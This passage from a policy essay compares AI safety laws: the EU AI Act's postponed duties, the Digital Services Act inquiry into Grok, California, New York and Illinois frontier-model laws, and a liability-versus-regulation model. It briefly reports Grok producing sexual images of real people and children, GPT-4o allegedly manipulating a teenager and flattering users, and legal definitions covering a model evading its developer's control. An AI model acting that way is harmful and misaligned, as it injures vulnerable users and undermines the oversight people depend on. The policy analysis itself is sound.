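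None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 6*).

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. That is a fair reason to postpone a vague duty, since a company can't easily tell whether a remaining risk is "acceptable" without a standard. But the EU postponed only the assessments, so companies can keep selling the systems in the meantime. The Act also largely exempts systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly redesign them.

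Classifying a chatbot by use is difficult when people use it for many purposes. The Commission tried to address this in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026). As Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* explains, a provider must describe each use of a general-purpose system, and can't avoid the high-risk rules with a disclaimer if people are realistically going to use the system for a high-risk purpose. This closes the loophole only for uses on the high-risk list, which doesn't include keeping a lonely person company. A developer would probably have to follow the rules for medical devices if it sold its chatbot as a treatment for depression, but probably not if users merely treated the chatbot as a therapist.

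Since August 2025, the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but the Act uses that term only for harms that can spread on a large scale.

### An exemption for low stakes

Article 6 also takes a stakes-based approach by exempting a system with a listed use from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm to anyone's health, safety or rights. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment that somebody else makes. A program that sorts job applications by date could qualify. The exemption never covers the profiling of individuals, so a program that scores applicants from their personal data would still fall under the high-risk rules.

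This is a better test of low stakes than Altman's comparison with future systems because it depends on how much a system can affect a decision about a person, which doesn't change when somebody builds a more dangerous system. The provider must also write down its reasoning before selling the system.

The Commission may, but need not, add new grounds for exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must remove an existing ground if there is equally good evidence that the ground endangers people.

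The weak point is that providers decide for themselves whether they are exempt. Authorities see the written reasoning only if they ask for it, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that the Omnibus reduced what exempt providers have to register. This makes it harder for outsiders to spot a doubtful exemption. The Commission had until February 2026 to publish practical examples of what qualifies, and missed the deadline by at least three months.

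### Testing on people who have agreed to it

The Act lets a provider test a high-risk system on real people before selling it. The test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Subjects must consent, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* requires the provider to tell them the test's purpose, length and possible inconvenience, and how to have the system's decisions about them reversed or disregarded. They may refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it. The provider must also date and document their consent and give them a copy.

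These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and they meet several of van de Poel's conditions for a responsible experiment. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* describes an exception for the police when asking for consent would prevent the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on the subjects.

Because of the postponement, the more careful company has more to do. A company that tests a hiring tool under these rules must get every applicant's informed consent. If it sells the tool before December 2027 without testing it this way, it needs neither that consent nor a high-risk assessment, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. The Act treats testing and selling as different activities even when people face the same risk in both, which is the distinction Mollen found hard to defend.

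The consent rules also don't cover ordinary chatbots, so they would not have required OpenAI to get users' consent before giving some of them the flattering version of GPT-4o in its A/B test.

### Grok and the duty to assess first

Another EU law does require some companies to assess a new function before launching it, whatever its intended use. Article 34 of *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the Digital Services Act, applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess their systemic risks every year and before deploying any function likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. Systemic risks include harm to children and to people's physical or mental well-being.

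The first big test of this duty for AI is Grok, the chatbot built into the social media platform X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users discovered that Grok would undress real people, including children, in photographs if asked. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report beforehand.

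Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Article 34 covers a platform's "related systems" as well as the platform itself, and Vergnolle concludes that Grok is one or the other, even though X might argue that it is a separate service. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

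This case strongly supports assessment before release. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, so nobody needed to release Grok to discover the danger. A tester with a consenting adult's photograph could have found the fault in minutes. The case also shows that a duty to assess harms achieves little if the company decides what to assess and rates its own risk as low.

Enforcement has been slow. The Grok investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the fine followed a two-year investigation and that X is challenging it in court with the US government's backing. If the Grok case takes as long, the decision will come in early 2028.

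The Commission's case against TikTok may matter more for chatbots. On 6 November 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its video feed can lead users into long runs of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the inadequate assessment is itself a breach. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed caused any particular teenager's death, which is what makes lawsuits over suicide so difficult. It is also looking at harm that builds up over many videos, much as the harm Raine described built up over many messages.

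OpenAI will soon have the same duty. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, more than four years after ChatGPT's release. A threshold based on size makes sense for limiting total harm, but it doesn't protect the early users of a product that is dangerous to a few of them. If a chatbot had 20 million weekly users in the EU and 0.15 per cent of them showed signs of suicidal planning, the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, that would be 30,000 people a week on a service that may be too small for Article 34 to apply.

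The EU also responded to Grok with a ban. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains that since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or child abuse material. Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed another law or only had to enforce the one it had. A ban is easier to enforce, because nobody has to argue about whether an assessment was good enough. But legislators can ban only the problems they already know about, while an assessment is supposed to find new ones.

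### American laws about catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

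- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of those risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law does not require them to assess lesser harms before a release, and it gives no official the power to block one.

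A single death can count as a critical safety incident if it results from someone stealing or tampering with the model, or from the developer losing control of it. A suicide after months of ordinary conversation doesn't count, and the invented chatbot's 80 deaths wouldn't either, because they involve none of the conduct on the list.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Negotiations with the governor removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1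 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also concerns catastrophic risk. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, which is better than trusting the company's word. But if the framework covers only catastrophes, the auditor has no reason to examine how a chatbot responds to a teenager in despair.

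There is a good argument for concentrating on catastrophes. Ordinary law already lets a bereaved family sue, but no company could pay for a million deaths, and a large enough disaster might leave no courts to order payment. Druzin and colleagues complain that the EU's AI Act "does not directly confront" the risk of human extinction. The argument for concentrating on catastrophes works only if ordinary law protects individuals reasonably well.

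### What protects one person?

An American family can sue a developer over a single death, alleging negligence, defective design or failure to warn, as the Raines have. A state can sue a company for telling parents that a product is safer than it is. In the EU, a revised directive extends strict product liability to software and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products that companies start selling after 9 December 2026. None of these laws requires an assessment before release, but a company that never looked for an obvious danger will have trouble persuading a court that it was careful.

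California also has a law that addresses this danger specifically. Since January 2026, SB 243 has prohibited companies from operating a companion chatbot unless they have a procedure to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users to crisis services, and companies must publish it. At least every three hours, they must also tell users they know are minors to take a break and remind them that they are talking to a machine. Injured users can sue. The law defines a companion chatbot as a system that can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which probably includes ChatGPT.

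SB 243 comes closest to what Raine asked for, because a company must have its referral procedure in place before anyone talks to the chatbot. But the company doesn't have to show beforehand that the procedure works. It could publish the procedure and still not know that its chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI has admitted its own can. Requiring companies to simulate long conversations before release would test for this weakness.

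| Law | Harm it concerns | What it requires beforehand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Harm to health, safety or rights from certain uses and products | Assessment, risk reduction and testing | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, real-world testing | Harm to test subjects | Informed consent, with an exception for police | Applies since August 2026 |
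| Digital Services Act | Systemic risks on very large platforms | Assessment before critical new functions | In force, with ChatGPT to comply by January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Published framework and assessment summary | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Published framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophe | Published framework, with yearly audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
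| California SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm | A published prevention procedure | In force since January 2026 |

### Approval beforehand or liability afterwards?

The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules made beforehand in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits have the advantage when companies understand a risk better than regulators do, and they are cheaper to run because courts act only after somebody is hurt. Rules have the advantage when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or would often escape being sued.

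AI developers know more about their systems than regulators do, which favours relying on lawsuits rather than regulation. Two other considerations favour regulation, but they apply to different harms. A developer couldn't pay the damages for a pandemic. It could easily pay them for a suicide, but many families will never learn about the person's conversations with the AI system or be able to prove that they contributed to the death.

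Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model the choice when nobody is sure how much an algorithm will harm people other than its developer. They find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough to produce the best outcome for society. When tests are cheap, though, mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to that outcome, even if the developer can't pay for all the harm it causes.

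A made-up example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. A company can build one of three products. The familiar one is worth 10 and harms nobody. The novel one is worth 14 but has a 10 per cent chance of causing 100 in harm. The careless one is worth 15 and is certain to cause 12 in harm. A test costs 1 and reveals any harm, and the company can pay at most 20 in damages.

| Rule | What the company does | Result for society |
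|---|---|---|
| None | Sells the careless product | 15 − 12 = 3 |
| Liability only | Sells the novel product without testing it | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Mandatory test, then approval if benefits exceed harms | Sells the careless product | 15 − 12 − 1 = 2 |
| Mandatory test and liability | Tests the novel product and sells it only if it is harmless | 0.9 × 14 − 1 = 11.6 |

Liability alone fails because the company is risking losses that fall on other people. If it skips the test, it has a 10 per cent chance of paying 20, which costs it 2 on average and leaves it with 12. If it tests, it makes only 11.6. Approval fails because the careless product does slightly more good than harm, so the regulator approves it even though the company could have built something much better. To refuse it, the regulator would have to know what else the company could have made.

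With both rules, a company that gets a bad test result knows its product is harmful. It expects to pay 20 to earn 14, so it doesn't sell. It also avoids the careless product, because it would have to pay for the harm that product causes and has the money to do so. But if testing costs 5, the combined rule yields only 7.6 for society, while the best option, the familiar product untested, would yield 10.

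The combination is attractive for chatbots, since simulated conversations cost little to run. But the example assumes that victims always win in court. If a court held the company responsible only one time in four, selling a product it knew to be harmful would cost it 5 on average and earn it 14, so it would sell the product despite the test result. A regulator that could also block products with bad test results would bring the total back to 11.6. So where victims seldom win, as is probably the case with suicide, somebody outside the company needs the power to stop a release.

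### Altman on licences

Altman proposed such a body at a hearing on 16 May 2023, when a senator asked him what rules he would make (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The agency would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also proposed tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, said that if a company was going to introduce something to 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it", and he wanted a safety review like those for new drugs.

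Two years later, Altman told the Senate something quite different. On 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be if America created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He worried about setting standards too early, and complained that OpenAI's products reached Europe late because of the process there.

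The two statements conflict less than they seem to. In 2023 Altman wanted licences only for future systems, and told the senators that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". At the same hearing, he defended iterative deployment for systems that were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect". In 2025 he was answering a loaded question. When another senator asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no, "some policy is good". He also said he had changed his mind because he had become more afraid of regulation going too far.

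Still, a licence that depends on passing tests is prior approval. Altman first proposed such a licence, then agreed that a heavy-handed version would be a disaster, without proposing a lighter one. Asked in 2023 which capabilities should require a licence, he began with a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence" a person's behaviour or beliefs. He was thinking of future models, but the Raines allege that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a year later, had that effect on their son.

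In 2025 Altman explained why some policy is needed by pointing out that people boarding an aeroplane don't think about doing the safety testing themselves. They don't have to, because a regulator must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers.
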